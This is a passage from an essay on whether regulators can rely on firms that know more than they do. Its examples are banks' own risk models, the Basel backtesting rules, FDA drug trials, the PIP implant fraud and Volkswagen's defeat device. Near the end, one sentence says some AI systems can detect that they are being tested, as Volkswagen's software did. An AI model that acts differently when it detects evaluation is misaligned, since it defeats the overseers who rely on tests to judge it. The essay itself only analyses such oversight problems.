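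In the model, a bank is either good or bad, and the regulator wants to tighten the rules only for bad ones. Banks look for arguments against tighter rules, and good banks find sound ones more easily. Some regulators understand every argument, but others understand only the simpler ones, and a sophisticated bank can show them a complicated argument that actually counts against the bank's case. A regulator who admitted he didn't understand it would reveal that he is one of the weaker ones and hurt his career, so he keeps quiet and doesn't tighten the rules.

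In the paper's numerical example, half the banks are good. Among the banks that an expert regulator leaves alone, 60% are good. For a weaker regulator, the figure is also 60% when banks are no more sophisticated than the regulator, but as they become more sophisticated it falls towards 50%, the same as if the regulator chose which banks to leave alone at random.

The result changes if regulators do not worry about their reputations, because the weaker regulator then admits his limits and accepts only arguments he can follow. If the bank's sophistication is 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1 and the regulator's is 0.5, he accepts arguments with a complexity between 0.23 and 0.50, while an expert regulator accepts those between 0.43 and 0.70. Both make equally good decisions. Hakenes and Schnabel assume that simple arguments are as informative as complicated ones and no harder to find, which may not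 be true of a flight-control system. Still, in their model the expertise gap does harm only when regulators hide it.

The paper suggests simpler rules, better-paid and better-trained regulators, and protection from career pressure. It offers no data on how often officials approve things they do not understand, and those who do have strong reasons not to admit it. But it identifies a drawback of relying on the firm that the simple comparison of bias and ignorance omits. An agency can believe that its staff have reviewed the evidence when they have only been unwilling to question it.

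### What the gap can justify by itself

Dessein also found that partial delegation, in which the boss keeps a veto, usually leaves the boss worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this. In its model, the veto is better at any feasible level of conflict, provided that it deters the subordinate from proposing poor projects and that poor projects are common enough. Certification is largely meant to deter poor designs in this way. A manufacturer that expects the FAA to reject a design may never submit it, so an agency that rarely rejects a design could be either very effective or useless.

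The expertise gap alone justifies seeking the firm's information, because guessing does more harm as the gap widens, but it does not justify handing over the decision. To choose between delegating, setting a limit, checking and refusing, the regulator must also know the firm's bias, the cost of an independent test and the harm of refusing. A wide gap makes the bias harder to judge, since an official who cannot follow the evidence will struggle to notice when it is slanted. A track record helps, and banks' risk models add to theirs every trading day.

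## Banks' own risk models, and regulators' retreat from them

Premise 4, that a firm will use and report its knowledge faithfully, is hard to test in aviation because serious accidents are rare and most certification files are private. Bank lending offers much better evidence. A bank estimates how likely a company is to default within a year, and a year later anyone with the records can see whether the company defaulted. After 2007, German banks made these estimates for thousands of companies, and a low estimate saved them money on some loans but not on others.

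### Why regulators accepted the models

In April 1993 the Basle (now Basel) Committee on Banking Supervision proposed a standard method for measuring a bank's risk from movements in market prices. Banks criticised it as inflexible, according to FX Markets' *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*, and in 1995 the Committee offered to accept their own models instead. Some banks then argued that their models were too precise to need the threefold multiplier applied to their risk estimates. The Committee kept the multiplier, partly because models could not adequately capture exceptional events.

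The Committee was also wary of relying on models for risks they did not cover. A bond can lose value because its issuer is in trouble, even when the wider market is calm. Banks offered little evidence that their models captured this risk for bonds, so a bank whose model ignored it had to hold the full standard capital charge. A better model could cut that charge by at most half, a limit the Committee later removed, as Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* records. American regulators relied on models more heavily. Their final rule, in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), required any bank with significant market risk to measure it with its own model.

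For loans, the argument for models began with the fact that the existing rules were crude. Basel I, the Committee's 1988 agreement, sorted assets into a few groups and required the same proportion of capital for everything in a group. A loan to a risky company needed as much capital as a loan to a safer one but earned more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the risky company. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks keep a standard method much like the old one or, with their supervisor's approval, use their own estimates of each borrower's risk.

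### How a default probability sets capital

Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within the next year. The rules convert that probability into a risk weight, and the bank must hold

capital = 8% × risk weight × loan.

Under the standard method, the risk weight for an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating is 100%, so a loan of €1 million requires €80,000 of capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) calculated the equivalent for a bank that uses its own model in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German lending published in the Journal of Finance in 2022. The median default probability in their data was 0.38%, which gives a risk weight of about 65% and a capital requirement of €51,900. If the true probability is 0.49%, the bank should hold €58,500.

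The risk weight rises with a borrower's estimated probability of default, steeply at first and then more slowly. Lowering the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point therefore reduces the capital a bank must hold far more for a very safe borrower than for a risky one.

### The same company at two banks

Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 of the largest adopted models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, and only after the bank had used a model internally for at least three years. Switching all of a bank's loans could take up to five years. Meanwhile, the banks reported default probabilities for all these corporate loans, but the figures affected capital requirements only in the approved portfolios.

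A company that borrowed from two of these banks might have one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default, and a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower in approved portfolios, where they determined the bank's capital requirement. At the median, correcting that gap would raise the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

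Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. For loans where the estimates did not affect capital, the banks predicted on average that 2.6% would default within a year, and 2.2% did. For loans where the estimates did affect capital, they predicted 1.8%, and 2.6% defaulted. The banks underestimated defaults on these loans in every year, through a recession and a recovery.

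The approved models were nevertheless better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. This supports premise 1, that the firm knows more, and makes the failure of premise 4 more striking. The banks had good information about which borrowers were riskier, but the default probabilities they reported were too low.

The shortfall was greatest for the loans the banks rated safest. The table divides the model-based loans into four groups of equal number and shows the capital required per €100 of unsecured lending. The last column adds the flat charge under the standard method.

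| Reported probability of default | Capital at reported probabilities | Capital at actual default rates | Flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 | €8.00 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 | €8.00 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 | €8.00 |
| Over 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 | €8.00 |

For the unsecured part of these portfolios, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About 70% of the increase came from the group the banks rated safest. The banks had put its average default probability at 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%.

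The €34.7 billion is a weaker measure of misreporting than the comparison between banks, because it also includes honest mistakes. Any group of loans chosen for their low risk estimates will contain many whose estimates are too low by chance. But chance should also make the estimates in the group rated riskiest too high, and they were too low as well, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

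### Did the banks know?

The banks charged more interest on the loans that they reported as safer. The average rate was 8.8% in the approved portfolios and 7.9% in the others, and the difference also appeared between loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that the banks knew about the risk and priced it, but did not report it to their supervisors, who do not see the interest rates on individual loans. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, and they could do so for only 11,759 observations.

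The pattern also fits the banks' incentives. Banks with less capital to spare and banks that depended more on lending for their income reported lower probabilities of default for the same company. The underestimation disappeared in the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks. Bank size fit less well, since larger banks reported higher probabilities than smaller ones.

Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when a portfolio won approval, so banks do not seem to have rewritten them then. The problem was worse in new loans. By 2010, estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Banks needed the supervisor's permission to alter an approved model, but some of the inputs were matters of judgement, such as the quality of a company's management. Loan officers could leave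 out an unfavourable impression without changing the model.

The low estimates may have more innocent explanations. A company may borrow from whichever bank is most optimistic about it, so the lending bank's estimate of its risk will tend to be too low even if every bank is honest. Or the rules may have stopped banks from updating their models quickly enough. Behn and colleagues doubt that the first explanation is enough, because of the interest rates on the loans. They question the second because banks with more freedom over their estimates had lower risk weights and higher losses, although that comparison was too imprecise to be conclusive.

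They do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they say their results are consistent with naive supervisors as well as captured ones. They also make no claim about whether the reform did more harm than good. Banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which may have helped borrowers. But for a supervisor deciding how far to rely on banks' estimates, an unconscious bias towards low estimates is nearly as bad as a deliberate one, because both leave the bank with too little capital.

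### Checking a model by counting its misses

Supervisors can backtest a market-risk model, which means comparing its forecasts with actual results, without understanding how the model works. Each forecast is a one-day loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) told supervisors to count the days when losses exceeded the forecast over about 250 trading days, roughly a year. An accurate model should have 2.5 such misses on average (1% of 250).

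Up to four misses put the model in the green zone, and nothing happens. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier on the bank's capital charge normally rises from 3 to between 3.4 and 3.85. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 4 and the bank must start improving the model at once. In the yellow zone the bank has to prove its model is sound, so officials do not have to find the error. If the problems are severe, officials can stop the bank from using the model to set its capital.

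Some accurate models will fail through bad luck. The chance of four misses or fewer is

P(green) = Σ C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4,

or 89.2%, so an accurate model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. Bad models can also pass. A bank whose forecasts cover 98% of days instead of 99% stays in the green zone 44% of the time. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, that bank is understating its risk by about 12%. The Committee acknowledged that no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also failing many good ones, which is why it created the yellow zone.

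Backtesting also needs penalties large enough to change a bank's behaviour. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, studied 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019 and concluded that the penalties were too weak. The more often a bank had understated its risk, the less likely it was to report switching to a model that would require more capital. After regulators in the United States tightened their market-risk rules in 2013, banks there understated their risk 50% more often, while the risk they reported fell by 35%. Smaller positions could explain some of that fall, but not why banks understated their risk more often.

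### Disasters too rare to count

Suppose a bank earns a steady income by insuring others against a market crash that happens about once every ten years, or one trading day in 2,500. The bank's losses may exceed its forecast on 1% of days, and the crash is rarer than that, so even an accurate model can leave it out. In about 90% of years there is no crash and the business looks safe. When the crash comes, it counts as a single miss, so the model can finish the year in the green zone even though the bank is bankrupt. The Committee told supervisors to worry more about large misses than small ones, but this guidance does not help them before the first large miss.

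Defaults by very safe borrowers present a similar problem. Take a bank with 200 loans in the safest German group, each with a true default probability of 0.53%. If defaults are independent, the chance that none of the 200 defaults in a year is

0.9947²⁰⁰ ≈ 35%.

So in about one year in three, the supervisor would see nothing to contradict the bank's estimate of 0.06%. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so a few calm years are even weaker evidence of the true rate. Behn and colleagues could detect the problem because they had data from all 45 banks over five years, whereas supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time.

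Backtesting weakens premise 3, that a valid test needs the firm's knowledge, for losses that happen several times a year. It does much less for the rarer losses that capital is mainly there to absorb. The billion-hour standard for airliners poses the same difficulty in a more extreme form. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in force since 2022, keeps backtesting but adds principles for deciding which risks banks may model.

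### Alternatives to trusting the model

Regulators could try to examine the models more thoroughly. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that used about 100 staff and included more than 200 on-site examinations. That is a serious effort but not impossible for a large central bank, so premise 2, that the regulator cannot catch up at acceptable cost, is at least open to question here.

Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, argued in 2013 for simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. The simplest is a *leverage ratio*, which requires capital equal to a fixed share of a bank's total assets, however risky they are. An official can check compliance from the balance sheet, and a bank cannot lower its requirement by describing its loans as safe.

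In 2017, the Basel Committee compromised by adopting an *output floor*, which prevents a bank's models from reducing its capital requirement below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. If the standard method requires €80 million, the bank must hold at least €58 million whatever its models indicate. This caps the damage from misreporting even if no one detects it. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank with enough high-risk loans can still report too little risk on its safest ones.

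In the 1990s two Federal Reserve economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, proposed that regulators should not examine the models at all. A bank would commit itself to a maximum trading loss for the coming period, hold that much capital, and pay a penalty if it lost more. Suppose that each euro of capital costs the bank c for the period, and that the fine is f for each euro of loss beyond the limit. Raising the limit by one euro costs c for certain and saves f whenever the loss exceeds the limit, so the bank does best to raise it until

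c = f × P(loss > limit).

If capital costs 5 cents per euro and the fine is €5 per euro, the bank will choose a limit that it expects to exceed 1% of the time. The regulator gets the level of safety it wants and learns something about the bank's own view of its risk, without seeing the model.

The same equation shows why such a fine would not work for disasters. To make the bank prepare for a one-in-10,000 loss, the fine would have to be €500 for every euro over the limit, and a bank that has just lost all its capital cannot pay that. Regulators would also have to collect the fine when the bank was weakest and they were most worried about its survival.

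A regulator can also build its own model. In its annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession and uses the results to help set their capital. In September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to invite comments on the models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Publishing a model lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also shows banks which assets' risks the model underestimates. For this reason, Behn and colleagues doubt that models supplied by supervisors would solve the problem, although they expect such models to be less biased.

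### What simple rules get wrong

Banks reply that simple rules misprice risk, and the German figures partly support them. At actual default rates, the riskiest group needed €14.30 of capital for every €100 lent, and the banks' models came close with €13.50. The flat charge of €8 is far too low for those loans and higher than necessary for the safest group, which needed €6.10. A bank that must hold the same capital against both has a reason to drop its safest borrowers and lend to riskier ones, as critics of Basel I complained.

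But the models' error was larger for the safest borrowers, for whom they required only €1.90 where €6.10 was needed. Across the four groups, the simple average of the capital needed was €9.40, while the flat charge required €8 and the models €6.50. The flat charge therefore came closer to the right total, although it did not rank borrowers by risk. This comparison uses the loans the banks actually made, and they would probably have made riskier ones under a flat charge.

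The choice therefore depends partly on which mistake is easier to correct. A regulator who sees banks moving into risky loans can raise the capital charge on that kind of loan for every bank, but one who suspects that a bank's own estimates are too low has to prove it model by model.

### The American proposal of 2026

On 19 March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed to stop using banks' own models to set capital for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems (Debevoise, 2026). The plan would apply to the largest and most complex American banking groups, currently nine. Banks could still use models for market risk with their supervisor's approval.

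The change is smaller than it sounds. These groups now calculate their capital requirement twice, once by the standard method and once with models, and must meet the stricter result, so the United States has in effect had an output floor of 100%. By the agencies' figures, the standard method requires $858 billion of the highest-quality capital from them in total, compared with $764 billion under the models, so for the groups taken together the standard method has been setting the requirement.

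A bank's own model does not always favour the bank. For credit risk, the models produce risk-weighted assets of $4.9 trillion, about a third less than the standard method's $7.2 trillion. But for operational risk they produce $1.7 trillion, which the proposed formula would cut to $0.9 trillion.

Banks' own judgement would still play one role in lending, because a company that a bank's internal ratings classify as "investment grade" would receive a favourable risk weight of 65%. The agencies' 2023 proposal would have limited this weight to certain publicly listed companies. A bank would therefore still gain by rating a doubtful company investment grade, though it would no longer gain by slightly understating risk in every estimate. The proposal provides some protection by requiring banks to use the same ratings in their own business decisions and to have them independently validated every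 year, including against outside information. The German evidence suggests that outside benchmarks help, because underreporting was less pronounced for the few companies with an external credit rating.

Regulators can abandon banks' own risk models without requiring more capital. The 2023 proposal would have raised requirements for the affected groups by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and it met fierce opposition. The agencies estimate that the 2026 version would raise requirements by 1.4% on its own, but that requirements would fall by 4.8% when combined with related changes to stress tests and surcharges.

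The rule was not yet final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the board to vote on it by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). The proposal did not include an effective date.

### Must the product be approved?

Premise 5 is that the product must go ahead even if nobody independent can check it. Bank supervisors have often not had to accept this. When German supervisors were not satisfied with a bank's model, they withheld approval, and the bank went on lending under the standard method. It had to hold more capital until it could make a better case for its model.

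This worked because the rules separated the activity from the firm's own assessment of it. An economy needs banks to lend, but it does not need them to calculate their own capital requirements. Defenders of delegation can easily confuse the two claims because the first is so obviously true. The same distinction applies to aircraft. People need to fly, but if the FAA had withheld approval from the 737 MAX, airlines could have kept flying older 737s. Boeing would have lost sales and airlines would have waited longer for a new aircraft, but that would have done much less harm than having no air travel.

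Premise 5 is therefore a claim about the next best option. It is strong when delay does serious harm and the public has nothing tolerable to fall back on, and weak when a cruder rule or an older product would do for a while. A regulator can also weaken it in advance by preparing a fallback that does not depend on the firm's word. The fallback should be strict enough that the firm would rather produce evidence and seek approval than remain under it.

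The German system had such a fallback but did not let supervisors use it for long. Banks that chose the model-based approach had to move nearly all their portfolios to it, typically within five years, so a supervisor's refusal usually only delayed approval. The regulations also set slightly lower capital requirements, on average, for banks with models, to compensate them for the cost of building the models. Banks awaiting approval would therefore save money once supervisors granted it.

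Approval can also make premise 5 truer over time. Before 2007, refusing a model would have left a German bank roughly where it was. Five years later, correcting the estimates would have meant finding €34.7 billion of extra capital or lending less. A study of British banks by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, which Behn and colleagues cite, found that raising capital requirements by one percentage point reduced loan growth by 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. A supervisor who discovers the problem late has a much better reason to leave the models alone than one approving them for the first time, so it is easiest to insist on an independent check before the firm and its customers depend on the model.

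## Medicine: who designs, runs and judges a test

Drug companies know far more about their medicines than the FDA does, yet the agency decides for itself whether each one works. It can do this because a well-run trial shows whether a drug helps patients even if nobody knows why. Drug approval is therefore strong evidence against premise 3, that a valid test needs the firm's knowledge. Regulators have had less success with medical devices when they judged the manufacturer instead of the product.

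### Four tasks in one test

Testing a product involves four tasks: setting the question, running the test, analysing the data and deciding whether the product can go on sale. For a drug, setting the question means choosing the patients, the dose, the comparison treatment and the result that will count as success. A different party can do each task. For a heart drug, a public institute could set the question, hospitals could treat the patients, a university could analyse the results and the FDA could decide whether to approve the drug.

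A drug maker's knowledge is most useful in deciding what a trial should test. Its chemists may have good reasons to expect that one dose will work and another will be toxic, but they have no special skill in counting deaths.

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients get the drug and which get a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should be alike in everything that affects their health, including things nobody has thought to measure. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know who is getting which, so their hopes cannot influence what they report. Side effects can reveal who is getting the drug, so the FDA's Robert Temple (2018), in *Data Quality*, suggests having one person run patients' exercise tests and another ask about side effects.

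If the groups fare differently, the cause is either the drug or chance, and a statistician can calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. Suppose that 62 patients die in the placebo group and 43 in an equally large group taking the drug. If the drug did nothing, each death would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The gap, measured against the variation that chance normally produces, is

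z = (62 − 43)/√(62 + 43) ≈ 1.85.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, so this drug would narrowly fail. The calculation requires no theory of how the drug works, but it depends on someone counting the right deaths.

### What the FDA does with a company's trial

Before its main trials start, a company usually discusses them with the FDA, and it can ask the agency to agree to the protocol, or written plan. The plan should specify which result will count, how the analysis will handle patients who drop out, and who may know which patients received the drug. The company should settle all this before anyone compares the groups, because a researcher who has already seen the results can often find some outcome, or some set of patients, that makes the drug look good.

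The company then sends the FDA individual patients' records as well as its own conclusions. Reviewers are likely to redo or extend the company's analysis, and may disagree with the company about which patients to include, according to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a page from an archived FDA handbook. The National Academies reported that clinical and statistical reviewers have frequently spent half or more of their time checking whether the data are valid. The agency also inspects trial sites, laboratories and companies, partly to verify the data, according to the FDA's *CDER BIMO Metrics Fiscal Year 2023* (2024). These inspections rose from about 650 in fiscal year 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*.

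This work takes a lot of expertise, but it is mostly expertise in medicine and statistics that many people outside the company have. The FDA can hire a cardiologist who has never worked for the maker of a heart drug. The FAA would have much more trouble finding someone who has designed a Boeing wing but never worked for Boeing.

Companies generally send European drug regulators less detailed data, aggregated in a format that does not allow further analysis, according to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*. The European Medicines Agency has been piloting the analysis of individual patients' data and aims to make its submission routine in 2028, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*. Two regulators of the same products have therefore differed in how much of the analysis they left to the companies, which suggests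 that the technology did not dictate the choice.

### A heart drug that failed on a recount

In the late 1970s the drug company Ciba-Geigy tested Anturane, a gout drug, on more than 1,500 people who had recently had a heart attack. The company hoped the drug would prevent further heart attacks through its effect on platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. This was one of the first large trials of its kind run by a company, as government agencies had run most of the earlier ones.

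It did not seem to prevent them. But the company reported 43 deaths from heart causes in the Anturane group and 62 in the placebo group, the figures used in the calculation above. In the first six months, it reported 6 sudden deaths with Anturane and 24 with placebo. The New England Journal of Medicine published the results with a supportive editorial, and an FDA advisory committee recommended approval.

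FDA staff became suspicious when the National Institutes of Health told them that one patient's recorded cause of death had changed. The application had left out the forms describing how each patient died, so a reviewer demanded them, along with the original handwritten records. Temple then checked about half the deaths and found many apparent mistakes, nearly all in the drug's favour. For example, the death of a placebo patient 20 days after a second heart attack was recorded as a sudden death, while the death of an Anturane patient 26 days after a second heart attack was recorded as a death from the heart attack. By the time Temple stopped, the early sudden deaths numbered 18 with placebo and 11 with Anturane.

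The overall result had a simpler flaw. The trial's organisers had removed nine patients from the count after they died, on the ground that they had been ineligible or had not taken their pills. Eight of the nine were in the Anturane group. Putting them back gives 63 deaths against 51, and

z = (63 − 51)/√(63 + 51) ≈ 1.12,

a gap that chance would produce about one time in four. The FDA refused approval in April 1980.

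Temple's audit of the causes of death also had weaknesses, because he worked alone and knew which patients had taken the drug. The recount of all heart deaths is more reliable, because it only requires including everyone who entered the trial. Nobody established how the bias arose. The trial had eminent academic advisers, and two universities audited it, so the company may not have intended to mislead anyone.

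Temple did not need Ciba-Geigy's expertise to find these problems. Understanding how the drug was supposed to work helped, because a drug that acts on platelets should mainly prevent heart attacks, not sudden deaths, but a cardiologist outside the company could have noticed that. Temple did need the company's records, which the FDA could demand because it had the power to reject the application.

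### What changes when the company pays

In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of the other studies favoured a product, about 76% of the company-sponsored ones would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their own results less often. The four papers available on harms were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a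 difference.

The companies did not seem to run their trials badly. Cochrane found no difference between them and other researchers in how well they randomised patients or followed them up, and the companies reported satisfactory blinding more often. The bias must therefore come from something that the standard checks miss. The reviewers' list of possibilities, as Medical Xpress (2017) reported it, ranges from how the question is framed to "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's and otherwise run the trial perfectly. Part of the gap may also have an innocent explanation, since a company that spends its own money on trials will try to pick drugs likely to succeed.

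Having outsiders do only the analysis may not help much if the company has already chosen a favourable question. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent industry-sponsored trials, 89% of which favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 93% when only company staff analysed the data and 87% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. Successful trials attract more citations, so these percentages would probably be lower for trials in general.

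### Trials that doctors never saw

A company can also mislead people by publishing only its good results. Before approving a drug, the FDA requires the results of all the company's mid-stage and late-stage trials, so researchers can compare the FDA's files with the medical journals. Erick Turner and colleagues did this in 2008 for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, the companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive, as *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts. A doctor reading the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

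Defenders of company-run trials reply that transparency rules have reduced the problem. Since 2005, companies have faced requirements to register trials publicly, which makes it harder to hide one or to change its main outcome afterwards. A 2007 law also required them to report results. The share of published randomised trials that were registered rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015, according to *Registration of published randomized trials*.

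Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* and found that reporting had improved. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. The published results made the newer drugs look about a fifth more effective than the FDA's data did, compared with about a third for the older ones. But the newer group included only 15 negative trials, and none of the five for vilazodone had appeared in a journal.

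Publicly funded researchers seem to have needed checks too. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials supported by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit. Trials that found no effect became more common afterwards, while trial registration was also spreading. Existing treatments may simply have become harder to improve on, but if registration explains even part of the change, public funding alone had not ensured honest results.

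The antidepressant files also bear on premise 4, that the firm will use and report its knowledge faithfully. The same companies that hid failed trials from doctors had reported them to the FDA, which could withhold approval. A firm's faithfulness in reporting evidently depends a good deal on who is asking and what they can do about an omission.

### The breast implants nobody opened

In the European Union, governments authorise private firms, called notified bodies, to certify riskier medical devices, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling breast implants with substandard industrial silicone. More than 400,000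 women in 68 countries had received them, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

Detecting the fraud did not require PIP's expertise, since a chemist with a sample implant could have identified the silicone. But TÜV was auditing the company's procedures, and a company can keep its records in order while hiding its raw materials. The fee gave TÜV a reason not to upset its client, but even an honest auditor could have missed the fraud without opening an implant.

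One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, and the case reached the EU's highest court. In 2017 the court ruled that a notified body's role is to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients can claim damages from it (Palmer and Campbell, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). It also found that notified bodies had no general duty to examine devices or make unannounced visits, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. The PIP case heavily influenced the revision of EU device law (Mezher, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, 2017), and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits and test samples.

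### Approving the developer

The FDA has also tried judging the company more than the product. Some medical software, such as a program that helps diagnose a disease, legally counts as a device, and developers update it much more often than a manufacturer could redesign a pacemaker. In 2017 the agency began a pilot with nine companies to test whether it could review each product less closely if the developer had a strong "culture of quality". This was a formal version of the second-order regulation that Downer describes in aviation.

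FDA staff examined how the companies built and maintained their software, and identified 250 measures of performance, covering matters such as complaints, defects and security. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law. The agency could not demand information beyond what the law already required, and nine companies had produced too few suitable products to try it on. (It needed special permission to collect the same information from ten or more.)

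The pilot also ran into problems that a new law would not solve. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. It could not yet say which low-risk devices needed only an appraisal. When reviewers received only a general summary of an appraisal, it raised more questions than it answered.

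The FDA remained interested in the idea and wanted Congress to allow a system in which appraisals of companies would reduce the number of reviews of individual products. The pilot included too few products to show whether highly rated companies make safer software. The same kind of evidence is missing for the FAA's judgements of engineers.

### A drive to Seattle

Car emissions offer a test of premise 3 outside medicine. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. American limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, were stricter than Europe's, so the group commissioned tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. According to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), a team at West Virginia University did the work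 for about $69,000.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them through Californian cities and up and down a mountain road. On these routes, the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills. Yet both Volkswagens easily passed the standard test cycle in California's official laboratory.

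The team found the discrepancy without knowing anything about Volkswagen's software, but could not explain it. They suggested that the Jetta's emissions rose while cleaning its particle filter, which accounted for only part of the excess, and warned against generalising from three cars. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem when speaking to regulators and offered a recall. In September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, it admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device". The software detected official tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the device.

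The admission came more than a year after the team's report. Outsiders could detect the fault for the price of a few cars, but they needed the maker to explain it. The maker did so only when regulators with power over its sales insisted.

The official system had failed even though the regulator decided what the tests had to answer and made the final decision. Manufacturers ran most of the tests, including those on cars already in use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked only a few dozen vehicles a year, and neither set of tests indicated a problem, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. Europe relied more on government testing before sale, which also missed Volkswagen's software. An independent tester who follows a published routine can be as easy to fool as the manufacturer's own staff, and Volkswagen knew the routine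 in detail.

The EPA had repeatedly caught companies using defeat devices since the 1970s, and had accused Volkswagen of using them in 1973. Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" test cycles and more measurement on the road. A week after announcing the violations, the EPA said it would start screening for defeat devices, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

### Where an outside test falls short

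A trial says little about harms that are too rare to appear in it. Suppose that a drug fatally damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, and that 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that none of them suffers this harm is

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

The company would need about 30,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and doctors might well attribute a single case to something else. The maker's knowledge is more useful here, because a chemist who knows how the body breaks down the drug may be able to say which organ to watch. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for rare harms than for whether the drug works.

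Outside testing also works best when the product stays the same. A pill that passes a trial should have the same active ingredient years later, but a developer can change medical software every week, and a trial of last year's version is weak evidence about today's. Repeating the whole trial after each update would be too slow, so someone has to judge which updates matter, and the developer is usually the first to know what has changed. The FAA had the same difficulty with the 737 MAX.

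A pill also cannot detect whether the person swallowing it is in a trial, whereas Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was in a laboratory. Testers can get around this by making the test look like ordinary use or by measuring ordinary use directly. That was fairly easy with a car, because the researchers could drive it outside the laboratory. It is harder when a product can detect much subtler signs of a test, as some AI systems do.

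## What developers of frontier AI know that others do not

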